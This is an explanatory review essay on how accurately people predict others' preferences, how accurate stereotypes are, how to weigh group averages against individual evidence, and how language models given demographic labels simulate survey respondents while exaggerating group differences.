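Random guessing would get three answers exactly right. People got about one more answer right for a partner than for a stranger, but believed they had got about five more right. Swann and Gill had similarly found that people in longer relationships were more confident but not more accurate.

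Partners do learn things about each other that they couldn't infer from their own opinions. In a later experiment with 104 couples, people who used their own strategy predicted their partner's opinions with an average error of 1.46 points and a correlation of 0.50. If they had copied their own answers, the error would have been 1.77 and the correlation 0.31. But according to Eyal and colleagues, Hoch's married couples would have been more accurate if they had copied their own answers. Whether couples do better than this depends on how alike they are and on the questions.

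When people get feedback about someone's preferences, knowing that person well can make their predictions less accurate. In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) gave predictors feedback about the other person's attitudes to particular products. People predicting a partner's attitudes used the feedback to adjust how much they projected their own attitudes, but then relied on their existing beliefs about the partner, which were a poorer guide to those products.

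Relatives who choose treatment for a patient have more at stake, and they often know the patient very well. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

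Tossing a coin would correctly predict whether a patient accepts or refuses treatment 50% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer often does much better, because many scenarios divide patients unevenly. Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that, among elderly outpatients, the most common preference predicted patients' choices as well as their chosen surrogates did. This is one reason Rid and Wendler's survey-based Patient Preference Predictor attracted serious interest. It also means that relatives' 68% accuracy does not by itself show that they know much about what distinguishes the patient from others.

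Surrogates also project their own wishes onto patients. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Most of the errors came from projecting a preference the patient did not share. Yet predictions that matched the surrogate's own wishes were right more often than those that didn't, as Hoch's results for spouses would suggest.

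### Imagining another view, or asking about it

People may rely too much on their own view, but telling them to imagine being the other person did not make them more accurate in experiments by Eyal and colleagues. The researchers described several of the experiments to 336 people, and about 68% expected the instruction to improve accuracy. In the first 15 experiments, participants judged emotions from faces and postures, or tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones or detect lies. In the next nine, most participants predicted how a partner or a new acquaintance would rate things like activities, films, jokes or opinions. Some participants could use any strategy, while others were told to imagine being the other person.

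Across all 25 experiments, people told to imagine the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people who weren't, by 0.23 standard deviations. The evidence that the instruction doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy. In the nine experiments on personal judgments, the instruction increased the average error but made no reliable difference to the correlations or the number of exact matches.

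Imagining being someone else can make people's predictions less self-centred without making them more accurate overall. In one experiment with couples, asking people to imagine being their partner reduced the correlation between their predictions and their own opinions from 0.57 to 0.37. The correlation with the partner's real opinions hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The number of exact matches rose from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 21, but in a second experiment with the same questions it fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

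The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of the 104 couples, one person predicted the other's ratings of 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partner answered aloud without using the scale, so the predictor still had to convert those answers into ratings.

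| Preparation | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

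People who asked about every statement had an average error 40% lower than a comparison group who could use any strategy. People who asked about only half the statements improved on that half and did no better than the comparison group on the rest. The questionnaire's items were designed to be unrelated, and with closely related questions, one answer would have helped people predict others. Still, the result shows a limit on how much a short interview can help someone predict a preference that never came up. It may also explain why earlier conversations about treatment did not make surrogates more accurate, if those conversations seldom covered the choice the surrogates later had to predict.

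Each condition had only about 20 couples, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. Asking unsurprisingly had a large effect, since the predictors had just heard many of the answers, but they barely noticed how much it had helped, which is more surprising. Their confidence ratings did not differ reliably between conditions, and the number of answers they thought they had got right was almost unrelated to the number they had. A person's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have evidence about someone or only a plausible picture of them.

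### Algorithms against acquaintances

Statistical models can predict a person's preferences better than people who know that person. In *Making Sense of Recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with jokes, where knowing a friend's sense of humour should be an advantage. They recruited pairs of people visiting a museum in Chicago together. Each person saw how their companion had rated four jokes, then predicted the companion's ratings of eight others. A recommender system received the same four ratings. It couldn't interpret the jokes, but it had learned from thousands of other people's ratings which jokes the same people tended to like.

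The researchers measured how often each predictor picked which of two jokes the person had rated higher, so guessing would be right half the time. The system was right about 61% of the time and the companions about 57%. Part of this small margin may come from the system having better data on which jokes are popular with everyone, which a companion can only estimate from their own reaction and a few other people's. A fairer test of insight into the individual would compare both with predictions based on each joke's average rating.

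Correlations across people avoid that problem. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, used them to study 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Their statistical model predicted each person's scores from their Likes, the pages and products they had publicly endorsed on the site. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for a Facebook friend's judgments.

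With about 10 Likes, the model was more accurate than a work colleague. It needed 70 to outperform a friend or housemate, 150 to outperform a family member, and about 300 to outperform a spouse. The friends had years of contact, but they gave their judgments on a ten-item questionnaire and had no training in how their impressions corresponded to questionnaire scores. The researchers had fitted the model to the Likes and scores of many thousands of other users, so it was built to reproduce the measure used to grade it. That gives it an advantage in predicting how people describe themselves, which may not be the same as understanding them better.

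A personality score is also easier to predict than a single preference. The score averages many answers, so the effects of wording and mood partly cancel out, while someone's opinion of one film or one medical treatment depends on many things that a general trait doesn't capture. A model could therefore rank people well by how outgoing they are and still predict poorly which of them would wear a sandwich board.

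## When does knowing someone's group help in judging the individual?

A person's group is most useful to someone who knows nothing else about that person, and it should matter less with every relevant fact. Statistics has a rule for how much less:

prediction = group mean + w × (individual evidence − group mean)

w = within-group variance ÷ (within-group variance + noise variance ÷ n)

The individual evidence is the average of n observations of the person. The noise variance measures how far single observations tend to stray from what the person is generally like. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the prediction moves from the group's average towards the person's own record. If the observations are independent and don't all err in the same direction, this weight gives the smallest average squared error.

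Suppose a cook wants to predict how much Mina likes spicy food in general, on a scale from 0 to 100. People from her region average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. Her rating of any one dish also varies with the dish and her mood, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 15. She gives the first dish 30. Both variances are 225, so w, the weight on her own rating, is 225 ÷ 450, or 0.5, and the cook should predict 45. If she rates four dishes and her average is 30, the noise variance drops to about 56, w rises to 0.8, and the prediction falls to 36.

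Jonas gives the same ratings but comes from an equally large region where the average is 50. The last two columns show the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across everyone in the two regions.

| Dishes rated | w | Prediction for Mina | Prediction for Jonas | Typical error, region known | Typical error, region unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
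| 1 | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 36 | 34 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Mina and Jonas have identical records, but the cook should still make slightly different predictions for them because they come from different regions. Economists call this statistical discrimination. As the cook sees more ratings, the difference between the predictions shrinks from 10 points to 2, and knowing the region helps less.

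Even before anyone has rated a dish, knowing both regional averages exactly reduces the cook's typical error by only about 5%, because tastes in the two regions overlap so much. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from Mina's region likes spicy food more than a random person from Jonas's region only 68% of the time.

Four dishes also count as four observations only if they are independent. If Mina rated them all on the same evening, when she had a cold, the cook learns less from them. An ice cream rating is almost no help in judging her taste for chillies, so its noise variance is huge and its weight is close to zero. In these terms, a demographic simulation has no observations of the person, while a digital twin may have hundreds, many of them about something other than the question being asked.

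People judging an individual face the same problem, even though they don't work through this formula. They need a reasonable idea of what the group is like on average and how much its members vary, and they have to weigh that against what they know about the person.

### How accurate are beliefs about groups?

Psychologists long defined stereotypes as inaccurate, or as exaggerations with some truth in them. Lee Jussim and his colleagues at Rutgers University argue that the evidence contradicts this. To test a stereotype's accuracy, researchers ask people, for example, what percentage of Asian Americans complete college, then compare the answers with a criterion such as census data. Jussim's team collected the correlations between beliefs and criteria from more than 50 studies. The table shows how many of those correlations exceeded 0.50 in studies whose criterion matched the group well.

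| Beliefs about | Shared beliefs, averaged over many people | One person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no figure |

Jussim calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology, since only about 5% of the field's effects are larger than 0.50. Shared beliefs look much more accurate than personal ones partly because averaging cancels out individual errors. But a person judging someone else has only their own belief to go on.

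Correlation ignores scale, so someone who thinks every difference between two groups is five times its real size would still get a perfect correlation of 1. Jussim and his colleagues also check how close beliefs are to the measured values, and count them as accurate if they fall within 10 percentage points or a quarter of a standard deviation. Wherever the researchers could make this check in 34 studies of race, ethnicity and gender, shared beliefs were accurate more often than not, or at least more often than they were clearly wrong. Inaccurate beliefs understated real differences more often than they overstated them. But the standard is lenient for small differences. A belief that two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation counts as accurate even if they don't differ at all.

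How accurate beliefs about a group appear can depend heavily on what they are compared with. Beliefs about national character barely correlate with how people in those countries rate their own personalities. But when Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) compared beliefs about how conscientious nations are with behaviour, such as how fast people walk and how accurate public clocks are, the beliefs matched the behaviour well. One possible reason is that people rate themselves against their neighbours, so citizens of a very punctual country may describe themselves as only averagely punctual. Researchers haven't settled which comparison is the better test.

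PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* reports on a review of gender stereotypes by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall. The average correlation between beliefs about gender differences and the measured differences was 0.77 for shared beliefs and 0.54 for individuals' beliefs. People underestimated how much men and women differ in occupations, academic performance and cognitive abilities, but overestimated how much they differ in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Preferences are more like social attitudes than occupations.

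Bian and Cimpian (2017) object that most stereotypes are general statements, such as "boys are good at maths", rather than beliefs about percentages. They argue that people accept these statements on thin statistical evidence and then apply them broadly. On this view, someone can estimate a percentage well when a researcher asks for one and still think in the cruder form at other times. Other psychologists point to mental processes that should distort beliefs, such as sorting people into categories. Jussim replies in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), that finding such a process doesn't show a belief is wrong, and that only comparing the belief with reality can. This answers the objection about mental processes but not Bian and Cimpian's, because they dispute which belief researchers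 should compare.

Jussim and his colleagues also argue that a stereotype can be accurate even if many members of the group don't fit it. They point out that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts even if Juneau is warmer than Boston on some day in January. This is right about groups, but it also means that a correct belief about a group can be a poor guide to one of its members.

### Exaggerated differences

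Political stereotypes are the clearest case of exaggeration. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports a survey in which 1,000 Americans estimated what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | Average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39.1% | 21.3% |
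| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Democrats who are Black | 41.9% | 23.9% |

People were wrong about their own party too, though less so. Republicans thought a third of Republicans earned over $250,000, while Democrats put the share at 44%. In a follow-up experiment, Ahler and Sood offered some participants a bonus for each answer within five points of the truth, which could nearly triple their pay. Their answers were no more accurate than those of the other participants, so the errors were probably not just a way of expressing dislike of the other party.

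Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a type of person comes to mind according to how much more common it is in the group than in a comparison group:

representativeness of a type = its share of the group ÷ its share of the comparison group

People then give too much weight to the types that come to mind first. One example is the belief that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of Floridians were 65 or over in the 2010 census, and far more were between 19 and 44. But only about 13% of the whole country was 65 or over, and no other age group was as overrepresented in Florida. In one simple version of the model, people multiply each type's true share by the ratio of that share to the national share, then adjust the results to add up to 100%. That would raise the believed share of older Floridians from 17% to about 22%,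 and stronger distortion would raise it further.

Under the model, a belief can be right about how two groups differ and still predict individuals badly. A trait that is several times as common in one group as in another can dominate people's idea of that group even if almost nobody in either group has it. The model also implies that people's idea of a group should change depending on which group they compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with groups of everyday objects. They kept one group the same but changed the group they showed beside it, and participants' estimates moved towards the types that now set the first group apart.

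The wording of a question may also matter. In research on women and men by the psychologist Joachim Krueger and colleagues, people rated how typical a trait was of one sex mostly by how common they thought it was in that sex. Differences between the sexes affected the ratings when the question called for a comparison.

*Exaggerating Accessible Differences* (Eyal and Epley, 2017) suggests that selection also leads stereotypes to exaggerate group differences. The stereotypes that come to mind most easily involve the traits on which people think two groups differ most. Some of these differences seem large because they are, and others because people happen to have overestimated them. These stereotypes should therefore exaggerate differences on average, for the same reason that the top scorers on one test tend to do less well on the next. Eyal and Epley found that the belief that women are more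 socially sensitive than men had some truth but significantly exaggerated the difference. The exaggeration was smaller for stereotypes that come to mind less easily, and also when participants judged individual men and women. Errors about a group may therefore not fully carry over to judgments of its members.

### Or do people overestimate everything small?

A rival explanation of survey results like Ahler and Sood's has little to do with stereotypes. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to hedge towards a more typical value, so they guess too high for small groups and too low for large ones. Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, describe this with an equation in log-odds, where the log-odds of a share p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

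log-odds of the estimate = γ × log-odds of the true share + (1 − γ) × log-odds of a typical share

The weight γ is lower for people who are less certain. If γ is 0.5 and a typical share is 50%, someone with perfectly accurate information will report 2% as 12.5%, 10% as 25% and 90% as 75%. Similarly, the cook should stay close to the regional average when Mina has given few ratings.

Marghetis and colleagues asked 400 Americans to estimate the size of 24 groups. On average, participants overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more than half. People with less political knowledge or weaker numerical skills hedged more, shifting their guesses further toward the middle. The average guess for the share of American adults with a high-school diploma was 73%, well below the true 88%. But if people had hedged from an accurate impression,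 the average would have been 69%, so their impression of the share may, if anything, have been slightly too high.

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Hedging explained the errors far better than biases about specific groups did. The same errors appeared when people estimated how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine. In YouGov polls, Americans estimated that 21% of adults are transgender, when the actual share is about 0.6%. Much of that overestimate could come from how people handle small percentages rather than from a belief specific to transgender people.

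Hedging is unlikely to explain all of Ahler and Sood's results, though. If people were equally unsure about every group, hedging would keep the groups in order of size. Yet participants thought rich Republicans made up a larger share of their party than atheist and agnostic Democrats did of theirs, when the rich Republicans' real share was only about a quarter as large. People who followed politics most closely also gave more distorted estimates for seven of the eight groups, although greater knowledge should reduce hedging. Telling participants how common each group was in the whole population did not improve their estimates for the parties.

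Hedging also doesn't explain errors about opinions well. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of the other support a policy. With the same settings as before, hedging would move people's estimates to about 55% and 45%, halving the gap. But Jussim and his colleagues found that Americans typically overestimate how far Democrats and Republicans differ in their values and policy positions, often by half a standard deviation or more. The evidence therefore supports the view that general hedging is a major cause of errors about small groups, and that people have a separate tendency to exaggerate the differences between the parties.

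Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people also notice and remember minorities more. In two of their experiments, 45% of the faces were Black, but participants' average estimate was above 50%. Hedging towards a typical minority share of at most 50% could not push an estimate above 50%. Participants also overestimated a group that made up a quarter of the faces more when it was Black than when it was White. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had objected that the evidence for this difference came from a single experiment, but Kardosh and Sklar report that it held up in a preregistered replication. They accept that hedging also contributes.

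### What people do with facts about the person

People rely much less on stereotypes when they know something relevant about the individual they are judging. In experiments by Locksley and colleagues (1980), participants who knew only a person's sex expected a man to be more assertive than a woman. After reading how the person had behaved on one occasion, they based their judgments on that behaviour, and the person's sex made no reliable difference.

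This result departs somewhat from the weighting rule, though many readers took it as good news about prejudice. Someone who believes that men are more assertive on average should still give that belief some weight after a single observation. Locksley, Hepburn and Ortiz (1982) described a similar result as an instance of the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to neglect how common something is in a group once a vivid individual case appears. Krueger and Rothbart (1988) found judgments of aggressiveness that were closer to the rule. A person's group still affected participants' judgments when they read about a single act, but not when the person had behaved the same way consistently over time.

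Kunda and Thagard (1996) reviewed experiments of this kind. Facts about the individual had an average effect of about r = 0.70 on people's judgments, while stereotypes had an effect of about 0.25 when people had no other information. Jussim later put the average effect of stereotypes at no more than 0.10 across the wider literature. Newer experiments show a similar pattern. Crawford and colleagues (2011) found that people judging others' politics relied on stereotypes, personal facts or both, depending mainly on how informative each was. Rubinstein, Jussim and Stevens (2018) found that personal facts also influenced implicit measures, which are meant to capture automatic reactions.

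These averages don't show that people usually weigh the evidence correctly, because experimenters decide how clear the personal information is and often make it very clear. When a profile describes someone as assertive, a stereotype about assertiveness can have little influence on the judgment. It can have much more when people are judging a stranger by clothes, accent or a single remark.

Stereotypes can also change how people interpret the evidence. In Kunda and Thagard's account, a person's group and behaviour affect a judgment at the same time, and each can change the meaning of the other. For example, people may picture a harder blow when they hear that a construction worker hit someone annoying than when they hear the same about a housewife. The weighting rule assumes that the judge reads the evidence neutrally before combining it with the group's average. If the cook assumes from Mina's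 region that her rating of 30 understates her liking, and treats it as a 40, the prediction becomes 50 instead of 45. The region then counts twice, in the starting point and in the reading of her rating.

Group information can make predictions more accurate when groups differ a lot. Brodt and Ross (1998) asked students to predict the behaviour and preferences of residents of "hippie" and "preppy" student houses. Predictions that fitted the house's reputation were right more often than those that went against it. But people with similar tastes may choose to live together, which probably makes these houses more informative than most demographic groups.

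Predictions that improve on average can also become less accurate for some people. Stern and colleagues (2013) studied how accurately people judged whether men were gay. Conservatives, who were more willing to use stereotypes of gay men, were more accurate about men who fitted those stereotypes, while liberals were more accurate about men who didn't. The weighting rule involves the same trade-off. If Mina's true liking for spicy food is 30, the cook's prediction after one dish will be 15 points too high on average, even though the rule minimizes total error across everyone.

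### Irrelevant details

People sometimes give useful information less weight when it comes with irrelevant information, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) named the dilution effect. For example, people usually make more extreme predictions about a student's grades when they know only how much the student studies than when they also read about the student's siblings and hobbies. Details that have no bearing on grades shouldn't change the prediction, but people seem to average them in, or to feel that the fuller description makes the student less like a typical hard worker.

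Hilton and Fein (1989) found that people relied less on stereotypes after reading details about a person that are useful for many judgments but not for the one they had to make. Details that were obviously useless for any judgment had no such effect. A judge who stereotypes less after reading a longer profile may therefore have learned nothing relevant about the person.

Some dilution may be a sensible response to the way the experiment is set up. People usually mention things in conversation because they matter, so participants may assume that the experimenter had a reason to include the student's hobbies. Igou and Bless (2005) found that dilution depended partly on this assumption.

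Although irrelevant facts about a person can make people drop an informative stereotype, merely feeling informed can make them apply a stereotype with more confidence. Yzerbyt and colleagues (1994) led some participants to believe that they had unconsciously picked up information about a man during a listening task, when they had learned only his occupation, either comedian or archivist. These participants judged him more stereotypically than others did, apparently because they felt entitled to judge.

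### Seeing other groups as uniform

The weighting rule also depends on the within-group variance, which people often underestimate for groups other than their own. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a student making a choice, and said that the student attended one of the two universities. Participants then estimated how many students at that university would make the same choice. They generalised more from one person's choice when that person was said to attend the other university. Park and Rothbart (1982) found a similar pattern between men and women. Men thought women fitted the female stereotype more closely than women themselves thought, and the same was true of women's views of men.

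Limited contact may be one reason people see other groups as more uniform than their own. If someone judges a group's variety by the few members they have met, the group will tend to seem more uniform than it is. The variance among two random members, measured from their own average, is on average only half the variance of the whole group. Among ten members it is 90%. Linville, Fischer and Salovey (1989) used a computer simulation to show how this could make less familiar groups seem more uniform. Limited contact can't be the only cause, because the pattern also appears between men and women, most of whom know many people of the other sex. The pattern isn't universal, either. Simon and Brown (1987) found that members of a minority could see their own group as the more uniform one.

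Overestimating how uniform a group is leads to mistakes about individuals, even if the judge knows the group's average exactly. If the cook believes that the standard deviation in Mina's region is 7.5 when it is really 15, the cook gives her first rating a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and predicts 54 instead of 45. Mina would have to rate four dishes before the cook gave her ratings, taken together, the weight that the first one alone should have had.

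## Do demographic labels make a model's predictions more accurate or more stereotyped?

A cook who knows only Mina's region will predict her tastes best by guessing the region's average. A language model that knows only someone's demographic labels is in a similar position, but it doesn't have the averages, so it has to rely on associations from its training data. Its predictions can be wrong because the labels carry little information about the person, or because the model has learned a false picture of the group. In the tests so far, models given only labels have predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table of real answers would. They have often greatly overstated how much the labels matter, although on some topics they have missed real differences between groups.

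### How a demographic simulation works

A researcher starts with a real survey respondent and copies a few of that person's attributes into a prompt, leaving out the answers. This example follows the format that Chen and colleagues used for Americans:

> Answer as one American adult with this profile.
>
> - Age: 58
> - Sex: male
> - Race: white
> - Highest degree: high school
> - Region: South
> - Political views: conservative
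> - Party: Republican
>
> How much do you trust the people in charge of banks?
>
> A: a lot. B: somewhat. C: hardly at all.
>
> Reply with one letter.

The model assigns a probability to each reply, perhaps 20% to A, 55% to B and 25% to C, and the software picks one reply at random using those probabilities. The researcher records that letter as the simulated person's answer, repeats the process for every respondent, and compares the simulated answers with the real ones. A distribution prompt gives the model the same profile but asks for the probability that such a person would choose each option.

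The random draw adds very little variety, although it could in principle represent everything the labels leave out, since two men with this profile may well disagree about banks. When Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts twice on American questions, only 1.1% of answers changed for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.6% for its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Simulated people with identical labels therefore nearly always got identical answers, so almost all the variation between simulated people had to come from their labels, whereas most of the variation between real people comes from other differences. Asking for single answers therefore somewhat exaggerates how much the labels matter, whatever the model has learned about groups.

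### Early results

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They took real respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, each person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and other attributes. GPT-3 then had to predict the person's vote for president, among other tasks. According to the review *AI-generated survey data*, its predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 in three election years. (These are tetrachoric correlations, which treat each either-or answer as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale and tend to be higher than ordinary ones.)

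GPT-3 also reproduced how strongly the survey's variables were related to one another. Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, such as race and vote, from 0 to 1. The simulated and real values differed by only 0.026 on average.

Voting is an unusually favourable test, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. A rule that used only the party label would also do well. The method failed for independents, whose label doesn't indicate which candidate they favour.

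*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that the opinions models express are closer to those of some demographic groups than of others. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2024) offered a more mundane explanation for such results. The researchers tested 39 models and found that the order and labelling of the options strongly affected the answers. After they corrected for this, the models tended to choose all the options about equally often. A model that splits 50 to 50 on every question will look closer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 80 to 20, even if it has learned nothing about either. The researchers could predict which groups a model would seem to match from how evenly each group's answers were spread.

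In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published CoMPosT, a test for caricature in free text. In their example of a nonbinary persona writing about electronics, the label dominated the text, though it was barely relevant to the topic. Later survey experiments have found the same problem in numerical form.

### Models against a table of real answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model adds anything to what the labels already imply. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks, with answers from 14,704 Americans between 2016 and 2024. They took another 16 from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, corruption and immigration, with answers from 91,774 people in 63 countries. The two Claude models and two versions of Meta's Llama, one small and one large, answered each question on behalf of roughly 100 of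 these people.

Their main baseline was a lookup table. For an American, it finds other respondents with the same degree, race, sex and political views, and predicts their most common answer. If it finds fewer than 20, it matches on degree and race alone, and if that also fails, it uses everyone. The researchers built the lookup table from half the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. The table below shows the percentage of answers each method predicted exactly.

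| Method | American questions, single answers | American questions, probabilities | World values, single answers | World values, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | – | 17.9% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

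When the models gave probabilities, the researchers counted the most likely option as the prediction. A dash marks a combination in which at least 40% of the model's replies were unusable. On the American questions, the best models were about as accurate as the lookup table. A logistic regression, which estimates a separate weight for each label, was more accurate than all of them, at 62.2%. It used the same labels as the models, so the labels contained information that the models did not use.

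On the world-values questions, every model did much worse than the table. Random guessing would be right about 15% of the time, and the weakest model was right 17.0% of the time. But exact agreement is a harsh test, because eleven of the 16 questions have a ten-point scale and a near miss counts as wrong. The best model's answers were off by 1.83 scale points on average, and the table's by 1.74. The models also had worse Brier scores than the table in both surveys.

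The lookup table has an advantage, as demographic baselines usually do, because it contains real answers to the question the model has to predict. The study's results show that models are a poor substitute for existing survey data, but they don't show whether labels improve a model's guesses, because the study did not run the same models without the labels. In Park and colleagues' study, a model with demographic labels beat the modal-answer baseline by about one percentage point.

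Asking for probabilities did help the models match the population. Chen and colleagues scored the difference between the simulated and real distributions of answers from 0 (identical) to 1. On the American questions, the difference was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. A polling firm that checked only those distributions would see an excellent match, even though no model predicted individuals better than the table did.

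Prompt details that should be irrelevant also affected the predictions. Listing the options in reverse order changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%. On the world values questions, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's. Some of what a model appears to associate with a group may therefore depend on the prompt's layout.

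### How much of the variation the labels explain

The same study compared how much people's labels explain their answers in the simulation and in reality. It used the stereotyping index, which is the between-group share among simulated people minus the share among real people. The most striking results concern Americans' political views, which the survey records in seven categories from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

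| Question | Variation that political views explain among real people | In the models |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the people who run banks | about 1.5% | up to about 67% |
| Whether men should work while women look after the home | about 10% | 60% to 69% |

Real Americans' confidence in banks varies little with their politics. The share with a great deal of confidence ranges from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories. But someone who relied on the simulation would conclude that politics largely determines whether a person trusts banks.

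These are extreme cases. With single answers, the median index was between 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model and the survey, so a typical label explained 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation than it should have. The American figures also rest on only three questions, because the index requires answers that run from low to high. To include the other questions, Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V. By that measure, Sonnet's answers were reliably more closely tied to the labels than real people's in 22 of 40 question-label pairs in the American survey and 23 of 32 in the world survey.

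Part of the typical exaggeration may come from small samples, in which groups differ somewhat by chance, raising the between-group share. If 100 people fall into seven political categories and their politics has no effect on their answers, politics will still appear to explain about 6% of the variation on average. Cramér's V would also be inflated, averaging about 0.24 for a question with three options. The models' figures come from roughly 100 simulated people per question, but the human figures come from the full surveys, where this effect almost disappears. The paper describes no correction for this. Chance can't explain a rise from 1.5% to 67%, but it could produce an index as large as many of the medians.

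The exaggeration still seems to be real, because Suchecki and Florès also found it among their 14,000 simulated Europeans, a sample large enough to make chance differences negligible. Their figure of roughly two to three times the real variance is also a better guide to the usual size of the problem than the bank example.

Pew Research Center found similar problems when it tested whether AI-generated answers could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The synthetic respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal (chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Pew used digital twins, whose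 profiles can contain more than a few labels, so extra information about each person does not necessarily prevent exaggeration.

The problem was no smaller in the more capable models that Chen and colleagues tested. Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku in both surveys, and the larger Llama had the highest median of any model on world values when it gave single answers. This is limited evidence about the effect of capability because it comes from only two pairs of models, and none of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

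### Gaps between market segments

Chen and colleagues examined how the exaggeration would affect a company choosing which customers to target. They calculated the percentage of each group that gave answers at the high end of the scale, then took the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the world values questions. Across the four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real gap.

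Sonnet picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of those on world values, which makes the larger gaps more harmful. In 28% of the world-values comparisons, it also produced a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 points or less. This figure reached 41% for two of the other models.

These measures are even more sensitive to small samples. Suppose 18% of every political group has great confidence in banks, and a researcher interviews 14 real people from each of the seven groups. The highest and lowest groups in the sample will differ by about 27 percentage points on average by chance alone, which is more than the study's threshold for a false split. The researcher would also usually choose the wrong group to target, because the groups don't actually differ. A fairer test would compare the models with equally small samples of real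 people.

Some of the errors are too large for this explanation to account for. One question was whether the government should do more to provide for everyone or people should do more to provide for themselves. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74. A political party that believed the simulation might write separate messages on welfare for graduates and non-graduates, even though the two groups hold nearly the same views.

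### Differences that disappear

Other results point in the opposite direction. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten high-quality US and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. They understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

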